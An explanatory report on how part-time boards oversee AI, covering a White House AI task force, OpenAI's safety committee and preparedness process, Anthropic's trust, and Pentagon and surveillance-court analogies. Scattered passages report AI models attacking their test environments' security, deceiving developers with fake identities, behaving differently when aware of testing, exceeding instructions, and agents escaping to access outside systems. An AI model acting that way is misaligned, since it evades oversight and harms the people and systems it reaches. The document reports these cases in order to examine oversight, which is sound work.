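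The Force has met fairly often by the standards of such bodies. It held its first official meeting on 15 October and another on 12 November, and on 3 December some of its members met the companies that had signed the White House Accord. The law would allow the Pentagon's committee to meet only once in the same seven weeks, or not at all. The leaders also responded to a particular event. Stan reports that their first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications, and they issued their warning to AI companies about late notification in the week of the first meeting.

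Officials had changed their approach by the November meeting. Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, an Egyptian newspaper article relaying Bloomberg, reports that they urged government agencies to limit companies' liability for cyber incidents for the next 12 months, and possibly longer. They thought the existing standards for taking action against companies might be out of date and discourage companies from sharing information. The change may be a retreat under pressure from industry, but it could equally be a sensible correction, since a company that expects punishment has a reason not to report incidents.

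Either way, the episode shows what senior members can add. The FTC's chairman and the commerce secretary attended, so some of the people who would have to change their agencies' policies were present. A committee of analysts could have made the same recommendation, but would then have had to persuade those officials separately. Even this group's powers are limited. A 2015 law that protects companies when they share information about digital threats was due to expire in December 2026, and only Congress can renew it.

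The December meeting produced the most definite results so far. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to form internal teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026 to monitor model safety. They promised minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and aim to have an independent committee of each company's board meet by then to review compliance. The accord had no such dates when the companies signed it in September, so this is progress, but the accord is still voluntary. Under these arrangements, the Force will depend on six other boards for much of its information, and many of their members probably have full-time jobs elsewhere.

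Critics have focused on what the Force lacks. MeriTalk quotes Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, who welcomed Clayton's appointment because the technology needs "serious, sustained attention at the highest levels of government". But he complained that nobody knew what authority Clayton would have, or whether he would review the most advanced models. Representative Josh Gottheimer, another Democrat, asked whether the Force would produce concrete protections or merely good publicity. Clayton has answered demands for firmer rules by saying that ways of managing AI risk will develop through dialogue with companies, as they have in other industries, and he points to the models financial regulators use.

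Another complaint is that the Force does not include the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps companies protect power grids, pipelines and other essential systems. Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, reports that experts think the Force could struggle to work with those companies without CISA. He had noted the agency's absence a month earlier in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (2026). Cairncross's involvement may partly make up for this, since he coordinates cyber policy. A senior official can get meetings with a power company, but CISA's staff are more likely to know which of its control systems are most at risk. The Force spent much of its November meeting on this kind of company.

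The public knows about these meetings mainly from White House statements and an unnamed official, who described what the members discussed and agreed. Such accounts do not show whether the members changed anything their staff had prepared.

### AI governance boards inside agencies

Under President Biden, the White House budget office first required large agencies to set up AI governance boards in a 2024 memo, M-24-10. Vought's 2025 memo, M-25-21, replaced it but kept the boards. The boards predate the steering committee and the Super Intelligence Force, and there should be about two dozen of them. There seems to be no public record of how often they meet, how many proposals they consider or whether they have ever stopped a project, and some may be far more active than others.

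The deputy secretary who chairs an agency's AI board also has a department to manage, so much of the work probably falls to the vice-chair, the agency's chief AI officer. FedScoop's *Here are the agency officials leading AI deployment under Trump* identified 17 of these officers in August 2025. Five were also their agency's chief information officer, five held senior data posts and three were chief technology officers. At least 13 of the 17 therefore had another demanding job, and some of the rest had other extra duties. The Treasury's chief AI officer, for example, was also counselor to the secretary.

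Combining the jobs helps because a chief information officer already controls many of the systems in question and can change them without asking another office. But the same person may then be responsible for introducing an AI system quickly, judging its risks and advising the deputy secretary on whether the safeguards are good enough. The chief AI officer can also waive some safeguards without a board vote, so a board that wanted an independent opinion would have to get it from its other members, such as the heads of the legal or privacy offices, who also have departments to run.

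Turnover makes it harder for a vice-chair to learn an agency's systems. The Department of Health and Human Services had recently replaced an acting chief AI officer who, according to Politico, was a Yale undergraduate when the department chose him. The National Science Foundation's officer had left in May. But others had stayed on from the Biden administration, including those at the departments of Agriculture, Commerce and Veterans Affairs.

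FedScoop could not find out who the chief AI officer was at several agencies. Homeland Security, Education, Housing and Urban Development and the Social Security Administration did not answer repeated requests, and the Justice and Interior departments declined to give names. The Biden administration published a list of the officers, but it is no longer public. In July 2025 the White House called the government-wide council of chief AI officers the main place for agencies to coordinate their adoption of AI, but MeriTalk's *Fed Chief AI Officers Council Emerges as Key Action Plan Coordinator* found no current information on its members or functions, and the budget office did not reply to a question about the council's status.

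## Have part-time boards at AI companies overruled management?

Two part-time boards at companies that develop AI have clashed openly with management. OpenAI's directors dismissed their chief executive in 2023 and took him back within five days. Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, went ahead in 2022 with a project its AI ethics board had advised against, and paused it only as most of the board's members were resigning. Neither OpenAI's present safety committee nor Anthropic's trust is known to have overruled management, but they do not publish their proceedings.

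### OpenAI's board in 2022 and 2023

In November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board had six members. Three were executives: Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and the chief executive, Sam Altman. The outside members were technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, Adam D'Angelo of Quora, and Helen Toner, who worked at a Georgetown University research centre. The board could dismiss Altman without asking investors, but its outside members depended on him and his staff for most of what they knew about the company.

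In May 2024, Toner said on the podcast *The TED AI Show* that the board learned of ChatGPT's November 2022 launch from Twitter, and that Altman had not told directors he owned OpenAI's startup fund. She also said he had repeatedly given them inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, making it almost impossible for them to know how well those processes worked.

*The Optimist*, Keach Hagey's 2025 biography of Altman, reports that Altman told the board a safety panel had approved three contentious additions to GPT-4. When Toner asked for the documentation, she found that the panel had approved only one. The book also reports that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the panel's approval. An outside director learned of this by chance, when an employee mentioned it in the corridor after a long board meeting at which no executive had brought it up.

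Sutskever and the three outside members dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then threatened to leave, many of them for Microsoft. Altman returned within days, and Toner and McCauley left the board.

Bret Taylor, who chaired the new board, replied to Toner's account by saying he was disappointed that she kept returning to these issues. He cited a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which concluded that the old board had acted because of a breakdown in trust, not concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances, and that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. These findings do not really answer Toner's complaint, because directors who cannot trust what managers tell them will struggle to supervise safety even if no particular product worries them.

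The dismissal also showed how hard it is for a board to use its strongest power. The directors had explained little to staff or investors beforehand, and they could not run the company without its employees. A power to delay one product would have been much less risky to use.

### Axon's ethics board

Axon set up its AI ethics board in 2018, with outside members including academics and people with policing experience. The board could only advise, but at first the company followed its advice. In 2019 the board recommended against putting face recognition on body cameras, and Axon agreed not to.

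In 2022 the members voted 8–4 against a small trial in which police would use drones armed with Tasers. A few weeks later, after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced a plan to develop Taser drones for schools. The plan went well beyond the trial the board had rejected. Members had urged him not to announce it, and nine of them, a majority of the board, resigned. Axon paused the project, and Smith said he had meant to start a conversation.

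The members had more influence by resigning than by voting. Their outside jobs probably made it easier to resign. But a member can resign only once, and then loses access to the company's plans.

### Who sits on OpenAI's safety committee

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has a narrower power than dismissing a chief executive, so its members can object to a product without threatening the whole company. When OpenAI (2024) announced the committee that May, four directors led it: Taylor (the chair), D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Altman. Five OpenAI employees were also members. Altman was therefore helping to check decisions he was responsible for, alongside people who worked for him. Paul Nakasone, a retired general, joined in June.

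That September, after a 90-day review, OpenAI made the committee independent of management. Carnegie Mellon professor Zico Kolter became chair, and Altman and the employees left the committee. A spokesperson declined to comment on Altman's departure, according to *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*. By then, the committee had reviewed the safety criteria and test results for OpenAI's o1 model. OpenAI's account of that review does not mention any changes requested by members.

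The committee's position became more secure in October 2025, when OpenAI reorganised its commercial arm as a public benefit corporation, which can raise money more easily. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation still controls it. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed the change in return for commitments, chiefly that safety and security decisions must come before financial considerations. The agreements also let the committee demand safeguards or halt a release, even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release.

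Kolter sits on the Foundation's board but not on the company's. O'Brien (2025) reports in the Associated Press article *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* that Kolter is allowed to attend all of the company's board meetings and see the information its directors get about AI safety decisions. The agreement with California names only two people, Kolter and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta. At the time, the other three committee members were also directors of the company, so in other meetings they had to think about its commercial interests.

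Kolter said the agreements mostly confirmed powers the committee already had. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the AI policy group Encode and a frequent critic of OpenAI, was "cautiously optimistic", especially if the committee could hire staff. But he thought the commitments might "just be the words on paper".

### How a release reaches the committee

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out who decides whether a model is safe enough. It covers risks of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The April 2025 version appears to be the newest public one. In May 2026, OpenAI still called the framework the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026), but in August the company was rewriting it, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

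Staff first run automated tests and collect the results in a capabilities report. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI employees, uses the report to judge whether the model has crossed one of two thresholds. A model at the High threshold could make an existing danger significantly worse, for instance by helping a novice to make a known biological weapon. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model at the Critical threshold could create an unprecedented danger, so OpenAI must also have safeguards in place during development.

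When a model crosses a threshold, staff write a second report on how the model could cause severe harm, what safeguards they plan, how well these worked in tests and how much risk remains. The advisory group can then recommend release, ask for more tests or propose stronger safeguards. It tries to keep its requests "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

OpenAI's leadership, meaning the chief executive or someone he designates, makes the final decision. Leaders can accept the remaining risk and can decide without the advisory group, which cannot "filibuster". They also appoint the group's members for one-year terms and choose its chair. The framework does not name the members, but a spokesperson said in April 2025 that Sandhini Agarwal had been leading the group for two months.

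| Body | Role in a release | Must it act before the release? |
|---|---|---|
| Safety Advisory Group | Assesses the model and its safeguards, and makes a recommendation | Normally, but leaders can decide without it |
| OpenAI's leadership | Makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk | Yes |
| Safety and Security Committee | Can review decisions and require reports | The framework does not require it |
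| Full board | Can reverse a decision or order a different course | The framework does not require it |

The committee therefore becomes involved after managers have made their decision, and possibly after the launch. In 2024 OpenAI promised that its leaders would brief the committee on safety tests for major releases, but it did not say how long before a launch. For risks that develop suddenly, OpenAI also has a fast track in which the advisory group's chair works with the company's leaders. Its description of the fast track does not mention the committee, although managers are most likely to want to act before outside members have read anything when a risk is sudden.

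Descriptions of the committee's power differ in ways that would matter in a dispute. Under the framework, the committee can review a decision and the full board can reverse it. Kolter told O'Brien that the committee can "request delays" until certain safeguards are in place, but managers could presumably refuse a request. The agreements with the attorneys general give the committee its clearest power to halt a release, and they probably matter most because state officials can enforce them.

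It is also unclear how much control the committee has over the rules. In 2024 OpenAI said the committee would approve a new framework with criteria for successful launches. But under the 2025 framework, the advisory group recommends changes to it and the company's leaders decide on them, subject to the same review as any other decision. If managers can change a threshold themselves, the committee may check their decisions against a standard it did not choose.

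Some harms fall outside this procedure. Kolter said that the committee considers "the entire swath" of safety and security issues, including the effect of chatbots on people's mental health. In 2025, the parents of a California teenager who had killed himself after long exchanges with ChatGPT sued the company. A product could do a lot of damage of this kind without coming near the framework's definition of severe harm. Committee members would then need another way to learn of it, such as their regular contact with safety staff.

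### What the committee is known to have decided

Kolter declined to tell O'Brien whether the committee had ever halted a release or required changes to one, because its proceedings are confidential. There still appears to be no public case of either. Confidentiality may encourage staff to speak openly to the members, but it also means outsiders cannot tell whether the committee quietly obtains changes or never asks for any.

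GPT-6 Astra was probably the most important release the committee has had to consider. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, that the model was the first to reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. This meant that, with the right tools, it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The 2025 framework called for OpenAI to halt further development of such a model until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release, then concluded that its safeguards were sufficient. It released the model two days later, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

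In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI wrote only that "we believe" the new safeguards were good enough for a level of danger it had not dealt with before, and did not mention the committee or the advisory group. Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*, a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report, says that the committee has the final decision on releases such as Astra. If so, the committee may well have cleared the model, but the article does not report a vote. No public document seems to show what the members saw, when they saw it or whether they asked for changes.

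The evidence on Astra would have been difficult to judge in a short meeting. OpenAI reported that the model refused 91.5% of a set of requests for prohibited help with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. A member might have asked what happened in the other 8.5%. OpenAI also gave both models very hard hacking tasks and an opportunity to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date.

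Four weeks later, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published less reassuring results. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, reports that Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in the institute's simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. For example, it created fake identities to deceive software developers. The model often seemed aware that it was in a simulation, so it might behave differently in real use, but it also attacked targets that it had described as real. A committee that saw only OpenAI's own tests would have had a more favourable picture of Astra than one that saw both sets of results.

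### Who shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

At the end of September, OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model had done poorly on alignment tests, and that it was more prone to deception than earlier models and more likely to exceed its instructions in pursuit of a task. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* attributes the decision to the company, and Jackson calls it "seemingly unilateral". Neither account identifies who made the decision, and there is no public evidence that the committee forced it.

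If managers decided to withdraw the model themselves, they deserve credit, since the news came the day before OpenAI's developer conference and some users threatened to switch to Anthropic. They may have expected the committee to refuse the model, but they had other reasons to withdraw it, including public alarm over OpenAI's escaped agents, so the committee shouldn't be credited with the decision.

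OpenAI described its procedures again on 18 November in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). A model now has to pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before the public can use it. The company's decisions at these stages "may be reviewed" with the advisory group and overseen by the committee. That is looser than the 2025 framework, under which the advisory group reviews every release it covers. The difference may just be careless wording, but the post does not specify which decisions must go to the committee.

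### A new member who is worried about OpenAI

Paul Christiano, one of the best-known AI alignment researchers, joined the committee in September 2026. According to the OpenAI Foundation's announcement, he sits on the Foundation's board and is a non-voting observer on the company's, although Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) describes him as joining both boards. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit.

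Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, puts the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI at 4% in the next year and 15% in the next three, though he calls these numbers subjective. He does not think the industry, including OpenAI, is on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He joined the board because he believes OpenAI could reduce it considerably. He wants people to judge all AI developers by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify, but outsiders cannot verify the committee's private deliberations.

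His appointment adds expertise that the committee needs. Like Kolter, he is likely to notice if a test is missing from a safety report. He also helped develop one of the main methods for training chatbots, so managers would find it hard to dismiss his objections as a misunderstanding. But the committee could still outvote him or fail to see a problem in time.

He is also a senior adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government office that evaluates advanced models. To avoid a conflict of interest, he will recuse himself there from anything to do with OpenAI and from all model evaluations. His role supervising OpenAI therefore deprives the office of his help with the work he knows best.

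He joined at a difficult time for the committee. Kolter had not commented publicly on the incidents in which OpenAI's agents broke into outside systems, and Сизов reports that OpenAI did not answer TechCrunch's question about what he thought of the company's safety practices since then. A chair may have good reasons to raise complaints privately, but if he says nothing in public, outsiders have to take the company's word that someone is raising them.

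### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust chooses directors, who can replace the chief executive, but it does not ordinarily approve individual models. The first five trustees, whom Anthropic announced in 2023, all had other jobs. Jason Matheny ran the research organisation RAND, Kanika Bahl ran the charity Evidence Action, Neil Buddy Shah ran the Clinton Health Access Initiative, Christiano ran the Alignment Research Center, and Zach Robinson ran the US arm of Effective Ventures, a group of charities. Matheny and Christiano had both left the trust by the spring of 2024. Richard Fontaine, who heads the Center for a New American Security, joined in 2025.

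The trust elects directors through a special class of shares. Its choices include Jay Kreps, chief executive of the software company Confluent, in 2024 and Reed Hastings, the chairman of Netflix, in 2025. Kreps was running a public company when he joined, like the executives in Stein and Zhao's study of distracted directors, so the busy trustees were relying on directors who might also be short of time.

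Anthropic must notify the trustees of certain actions that could significantly change the company. It doesn't mention the trust having its own staff in its public description of the trust, so the trustees presumably depend on the company for most of their information. They choose their own successors, which gives them some independence, but a large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's powers without their consent. Anthropic presented this as a precaution in case the experimental arrangement failed, but investors could also use it after a serious dispute.

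The trustees have had a limited role in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's counterpart to OpenAI's framework. Under the May 2025 version, which Anthropic has since rewritten, the chief executive and another employee, the responsible scaling officer, decided whether a model's safeguards were adequate. Anthropic informed its board and the trust of important decisions, and consulted the trust before the board approved changes to the policy. Trustees who disagreed with a release could complain or try to change the board over time, but neither would necessarily stop a launch planned for the following week.

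### Should the decision belong to the company at all?

The White House Accord also relies on company boards to review their companies' controls, but it does not appear to require them to approve individual models or to stop a release if the controls fail. A board could probably comply by hearing a report and asking a few questions. The signatories promised "four layers of controls and audits" to ensure that their models behave as intended. CBS News reports that the Accord is one page long. Trump called its standards "morally binding" and praised the companies for "self-policing".

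The outside audit may help directors more than their own review does. Toner's board had trouble because nearly all its information came from the managers it supervised, and an auditor could give directors a second account. This depends on whom the auditor reports to and who can dismiss it. If managers choose the auditor and edit its report, directors will still be relying on managers for their information.

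Jackson thinks that OpenAI was right to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra but that no private company should make such decisions. He argues that OpenAI has failed to contain its own models, seemingly took weeks to tell Australian officials that its agents had accessed government medical data, and has a financial interest in offering the best model on the market. Even if OpenAI behaves responsibly, Anthropic may take advantage of a delay, and companies further behind have more reason to ignore safety concerns to catch up. He wants governments to be able to assess models and decide whether companies may release them.

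His point about competitors is the hardest for a company board to answer, because OpenAI's committee can stop only OpenAI's models. The *Preparedness Framework* allows the company to relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly and keep its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's. These limits are sensible, but a less careful company could still lower the standard that OpenAI's committee applies.

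Christiano agrees that companies cannot reduce the risk to an acceptable level without national and international coordination. He also thinks they can do a lot in the meantime by slowing development where necessary and sharing evidence about how well their safeguards work. A government regulator could bind every company, which no company board can do. But it would need people with time to examine the models, and the leaders of the Super Intelligence Force all have other agencies or offices to run.

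## Does a board that approves nearly everything merely ratify?

Nobody outside OpenAI knows of a model that its safety committee has refused, but such a record does not prove that a board merely ratifies. An approval rate depends on the quality of the proposals as well as on how carefully the members read them, and outsiders can seldom see either. Two older government bodies with part-time members have also approved nearly everything: a Pentagon council that reviewed plans for new weapons, and a court that authorises secret surveillance. Enough is public about both to show how much an approval rate can leave out.

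### Why the approval rate cannot settle the question

If a board rejects only the proposals in which it finds a serious flaw, its rejection rate is the share of proposals that are seriously flawed multiplied by the share of those that it catches. A 2% rejection rate could therefore come from a board that catches every flawed proposal when 2% are flawed, or from one that catches only 5% of them when 40% are flawed.

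| Out of 100 proposals | Careful board | Inattentive board |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed proposals received | 2 | 40 |
| Flawed proposals rejected | 2 | 2 |
| Proposals approved | 98 | 98 |
| Flawed proposals approved | 0 | 38 |

Both boards approve 98% of what they see, but about 39% of what the inattentive board approves is flawed.

A careful board may receive few bad proposals because staff expect it to find the problems. Suppose 40 of every 100 drafts are weak. Staff may repair or drop 38 of them before the meeting, in which case the board has prevented 38 mistakes that don't appear in its voting record. If staff expect no questions, they have less reason to do this, and all 40 may go to the meeting. When a board's approval rate rises from 90% to 98%, staff may have learned what the members want, or the members may have stopped reading the proposals.

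Frequent rejections are not good evidence of care either, because a board can reject sound proposals by mistake. A board that rejected two in every hundred proposals at random would have the same approval rate as both boards in the table. Telling such boards apart requires knowing how many flawed proposals they receive or catch, or what changes staff make before the vote.

### The Pentagon's requirements council

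The vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff leads the Joint Requirements Oversight Council, which consists of the second-ranking officers of the armed services. The same officers sit on the AI Futures Steering Committee, so the council's record is some of the best evidence on how people in these posts act on a board. For 22 years the council ran a process in which a service needed the council's approval, first for a description of a military need and then for the performance required of the weapon that would meet it.

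GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2008) examines 203 major proposals that sponsors had submitted since 2003. The council had approved all 140 that completed the process. Another 57 were still under review, and six were inactive because their sponsors had not resubmitted them. Counting those six as rejections lowers the approval rate from 100% to 96%.

These figures leave out much of the reviewers' work. Reviewers sent some proposals back because the analysis did not justify the need or because they had technical objections, and the sponsors usually revised and resubmitted them. GAO did not report how many proposals went back or how much they changed. In one case, which the approval rate does not reflect, a supporting board noticed that the Air Force needed much the same landing system as the Navy and arranged for a single proposal to cover both.

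Other evidence suggests that the council was too lenient. The number of major weapon programmes rose from 77 to 93 after the process began. Between 2000 and 2007, the cost of finishing the programmes already under way rose from about four times their annual funding to almost six times. Some of this increase came from older programmes that had become more expensive. But the council was supposed to help decide which needs mattered most, yet it considered proposals one at a time without ranking them. Even if every proposal was sound by itself, the Pentagon could not afford them all.

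The services had sponsored 60 of the 90 initial proposals, and the combatant commands, which run military operations, only 12. Most members of the council were therefore judging proposals from their own service or a colleague's. An officer who will soon submit a proposal may be reluctant to be hard on a colleague's, although GAO did not claim to have found such bargains.

The council also had little analysis of its own. Army and Air Force officials told GAO that they had several hundred people working on requirements, while most of the boards that reviewed proposals for the council had 12 staff or fewer. The studies behind a proposal could cost several million dollars. Several of the boards said they lacked the expertise to judge whether a proposal was technically feasible or what it would cost, so council members often had only the sponsor's account.

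The Pentagon rejected most of this criticism. It replied that the council's process was never meant to be the main way of setting priorities, because budget reviews and other procedures also set them, and that the supporting boards had received all the money they asked for. Earlier in 2008, GAO had recommended that the Pentagon review its staffing for overseeing intelligence and surveillance systems, and the Pentagon had disagreed with that too. The Pentagon had a point about the budget, since approving a need does not fund it. However, GAO found that approved proposals tended to gain momentum, and that by the next major review a service had usually found money and supporters for its programme.

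### What the council changed

In 2009 Congress told the council to ensure that sponsors weighed cost, schedule and performance against one another. GAO's *DOD Weapon Systems* (2011) covers the seven proposed programmes whose performance requirements came to the council in fiscal 2010. The council considered such trade-offs in four of them. In two of these, it approved a choice the service had already made, such as the Air Force's decision to change the range and cabin space of a rescue helicopter to save money. In the other two it gave its own instructions, such as telling the Army to come back for approval if a communications system for soldiers exceeded a certain weight. For the remaining three programmes, the council did not receive the cost and schedule of each alternative, so even attentive members could not have compared them properly.

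Members also considered the most important trade-offs late. The services made them in a study of alternatives between the council's two reviews. For one aircraft landing system, the council reviewed a summary of that study four years after it ended. Service officials said that requirements rarely changed once they reached the council because so much analysis had already gone into them. That may be true, but one would expect the same explanation if the council were merely ratifying the services' decisions.

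Only one of the seven cost estimates substantially met GAO's standard for credibility, and none had an adequate independent estimate to compare it with. The council did not relax a single key requirement when 15 existing programmes ran well over budget, but most of them were already in production, when changing the requirements might have saved little. For one programme still in development, a set of satellite communications terminals, the council concluded that the requirements were unaffordable and asked for alternatives.

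One case shows a supporting board using real power. The Air Force's plan for a new helicopter was $1.3 billion short of full funding through 2015, and the board's chairman told the service to fix this before going to the council. About eight months later the Air Force returned with a fully funded plan, which the council approved. An approval rate would count this as just another approval. But a change made to win approval may not last. The Air Force also promised to pay in full for its part of the landing system, then provided only about 30% of the estimated amount in the next two budgets.

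GAO's review also provides a rough test of the council's attention. The council required sponsors to say whether a proposed capability would duplicate an existing one. Three of the 12 initial proposals it approved in fiscal 2010 did not address this, and the council did not deal with the omission in any of them. For this kind of flaw, which anyone with a checklist could have found, *d* was zero out of three. However, the sample is tiny, and the members may have thought the omission unimportant.

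GAO concluded that the council would remain a "marginal player" in matching the Pentagon's weapons to its budget unless it engaged earlier and examined the estimates more closely. The Joint Staff partly agreed with all five of GAO's recommendations. It proposed that the supporting boards see the studies of alternatives and send only exceptional cases to the council, which would save the senior members' time but let others decide which cases were exceptional. Joint Staff officials told GAO during a later review that the council had begun to consider affordability and possible duplication.

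These changes did not save the process. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2025) complains that the services wrote papers, the council "rubber stamped" them a couple of years later, and then nothing happened. On 20 August 2025, Hegseth and his deputy, Steve Feinberg, ordered the Pentagon to abolish the process within 120 days, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Hegseth Cuts JCIDS in Move to Speed Weapons Development*. The details are in a memo dated 7 November from the Office of the Secretary of War (the administration's new name for the Office of the Secretary of Defense), *Reforming the Joint Requirements Process to Accelerate Fielding of Warfighting Capabilities* (2025). The council must stop approving individual services' requirements as far as the law allows, and instead rank the military's most important operational problems once a year.

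Ranking problems may be a better use of the members' time, because GAO thought the council was neglecting that job and nobody can do it by approving everything. A new board will then recommend money for work on the highest-ranked problems, and in exceptional cases can propose changing or ending a service's programme. The deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs co-chair it, as they do the AI steering committee. But the services now approve most of their own requirements, so somebody else will have to catch any bad proposals that the council used to catch.

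### The surveillance court

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court decides whether the US government may wiretap or search suspected agents of foreign powers, including spies and terrorists. Its 11 judges continue to hear cases on their federal district courts. They take turns on duty in Washington, usually for a week at a time, with help from full-time staff attorneys.

Critics have often called the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court a rubber stamp because it approves more than 99% of applications. Walton (2013), then the court's presiding judge, replied in two letters to Congress that the figure counts only final applications. The government normally has to send a proposed version at least seven days before it wants a decision. A staff attorney checks this version against the law, often phones the Justice Department with questions, and writes an analysis for the judge that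 identifies any weaknesses.

The judge reads both documents and may be inclined to approve the application, ask for more facts, add conditions or call a hearing. The attorney tells the government the judge's view, and the government can then revise the application, argue for it at a hearing, submit it unchanged or drop it. If the government drops the application, it may never be counted in the approval rate.

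The court had begun to count these changes. From July to September 2013, its questions or actions led to substantive changes in 24.4% of the matters before it, either to the information the government provided or to the powers it received. This excluded corrections of typing errors. Walton thought the three months were probably typical, but he acknowledged that because most of the exchanges were informal, it could be a matter of judgement whether a change was substantial and whether the court alone had caused it.

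The law professor Stephen Vladeck told CIO, a technology magazine, that the 24.4% figure was "practically useless" without a better idea of what the court was objecting to. Cutting a wiretap from 90 days to 30 is a bigger change than adding a paragraph to an application, but each could count as one change. The figure at least shows that people at the court were reading the applications, but it does not show how demanding they were.

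A 2015 law has since required the court's annual figures to include how many applications it granted, modified and denied, and how often it appointed an outside adviser, according to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Director's Report on Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Courts' Activities*. U.S. Department of Justice (2026) gives both these figures and the government's own count for 2025, and the two look very different. In the government's count, the court approved all 250 final applications that involved electronic surveillance and changed the orders in only eight. The court's figures cover proposed applications for surveillance or searches. Of 257, it granted 157 unchanged, modified 82, denied 15 in part and denied three in full.

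By the first count, the court approved everything, and by the second, it changed or refused 39% of what it received. The government filed 254 final applications, three fewer than it had proposed, presumably because it dropped three that the court would not grant. The 39% does not prove that the court has become stricter since 2013, because the 2013 figure used a different definition. Some of the changes may also have been unrelated to the judges' questions.

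Ordinary courts approve wiretaps in criminal cases at an even higher rate. Walton pointed out that only five of 13,593 applications failed between 2008 and 2012, or about one in 2,700. Government lawyers know what judges require and have little reason to submit an application that will obviously fail. The same is probably true of a good safety team at an AI company.

### What the judges could not see

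The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's procedure, though it looks careful, failed badly in the case of Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. The FBI suspected him of working with Russia. The court approved surveillance of him in October 2016 and renewed it three times in 2017, and a different judge handled each application. In December 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general, Michael Horowitz, reported 17 significant errors and omissions in the four applications, seven of them in the first.

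Several of the FBI's errors and omissions would have mattered to a judge. The FBI did not tell the court that Page had been an approved contact of another US agency, to which he had reported some of his dealings with Russian intelligence officers. It also overstated how far it had confirmed earlier information from Christopher Steele, a former British spy whose reports it relied on. When one of Steele's main sources contradicted parts of those reports in early 2017, the FBI left this out of the renewals. Before the last renewal, an FBI lawyer altered an email to say that Page had not been a source for the other agency. The lawyer later pleaded guilty. The Justice Department has since conceded that at least the last two applications did not justify surveillance.

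More reading time alone would not have prevented this. The judges and their attorneys could compare the FBI's statements with the law, but nobody at the court had the FBI's files or argued on Page's behalf. Walton had explained that the court keeps the attorney's analysis and the judge's notes for whoever considers a renewal. In Page's case, those records showed later judges what colleagues had concluded from the same incomplete facts.

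A board can therefore have a high *d* for flaws visible in its papers and a very low *d* for facts left out of them. The share of applications that the court changes mostly measures how well it deals with visible flaws. If an AI company's managers omitted a failed test from a safety report, committee members could read every page and still approve the release in good faith. They would need a way to check the report against other sources, such as direct contact with the people who ran the tests.

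The Page case was unusual and politically sensitive, so it does not show how often the court approved flawed applications. Horowitz's office then examined 29 others. It could not find the FBI's supporting file for four of them, and it found apparent errors in all the other 25. The Justice Department eventually counted 209 errors in the 29 applications but judged only four of them material, meaning important enough to matter to the court's decision. Judged by the total, the applications were careless, but so few errors were material that most applications were probably good enough to approve. An auditor has to say how serious each flaw is, or the count will mislead people as badly as an approval rate does.

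### Better tests than the approval rate

The simplest improvement on the approval rate as a measure is to count the changes staff make because of a board's questions. Someone outside the programme should decide which changes are substantive, because staff can leave an obvious mistake in a draft to give members something to correct. It also helps to check whether the changes last, because some, like the Air Force's promise to pay for its landing system, do not.

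A board can also publish how many proposals it returned and how many their sponsors withdrew. Readers can learn more from the six inactive proposals at the Pentagon's council and the three that the surveillance court refused in full than from a list of approvals, even though the numbers are small. If sponsors never withdraw a proposal, either the staff prepare proposals very well or they have no reason to fear rejection. Short interviews with the people who write the proposals might show which explanation is right.

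Written reasons help an auditor see what the members knew. They should record the main weakness in the proposal, who raised it and why the board approved anyway. An auditor learns little from them if the staff who wrote the proposal also write the reasons and the members just sign them. The surveillance court's practice is better, because an attorney who works for the court writes down the objections before the judge decides.

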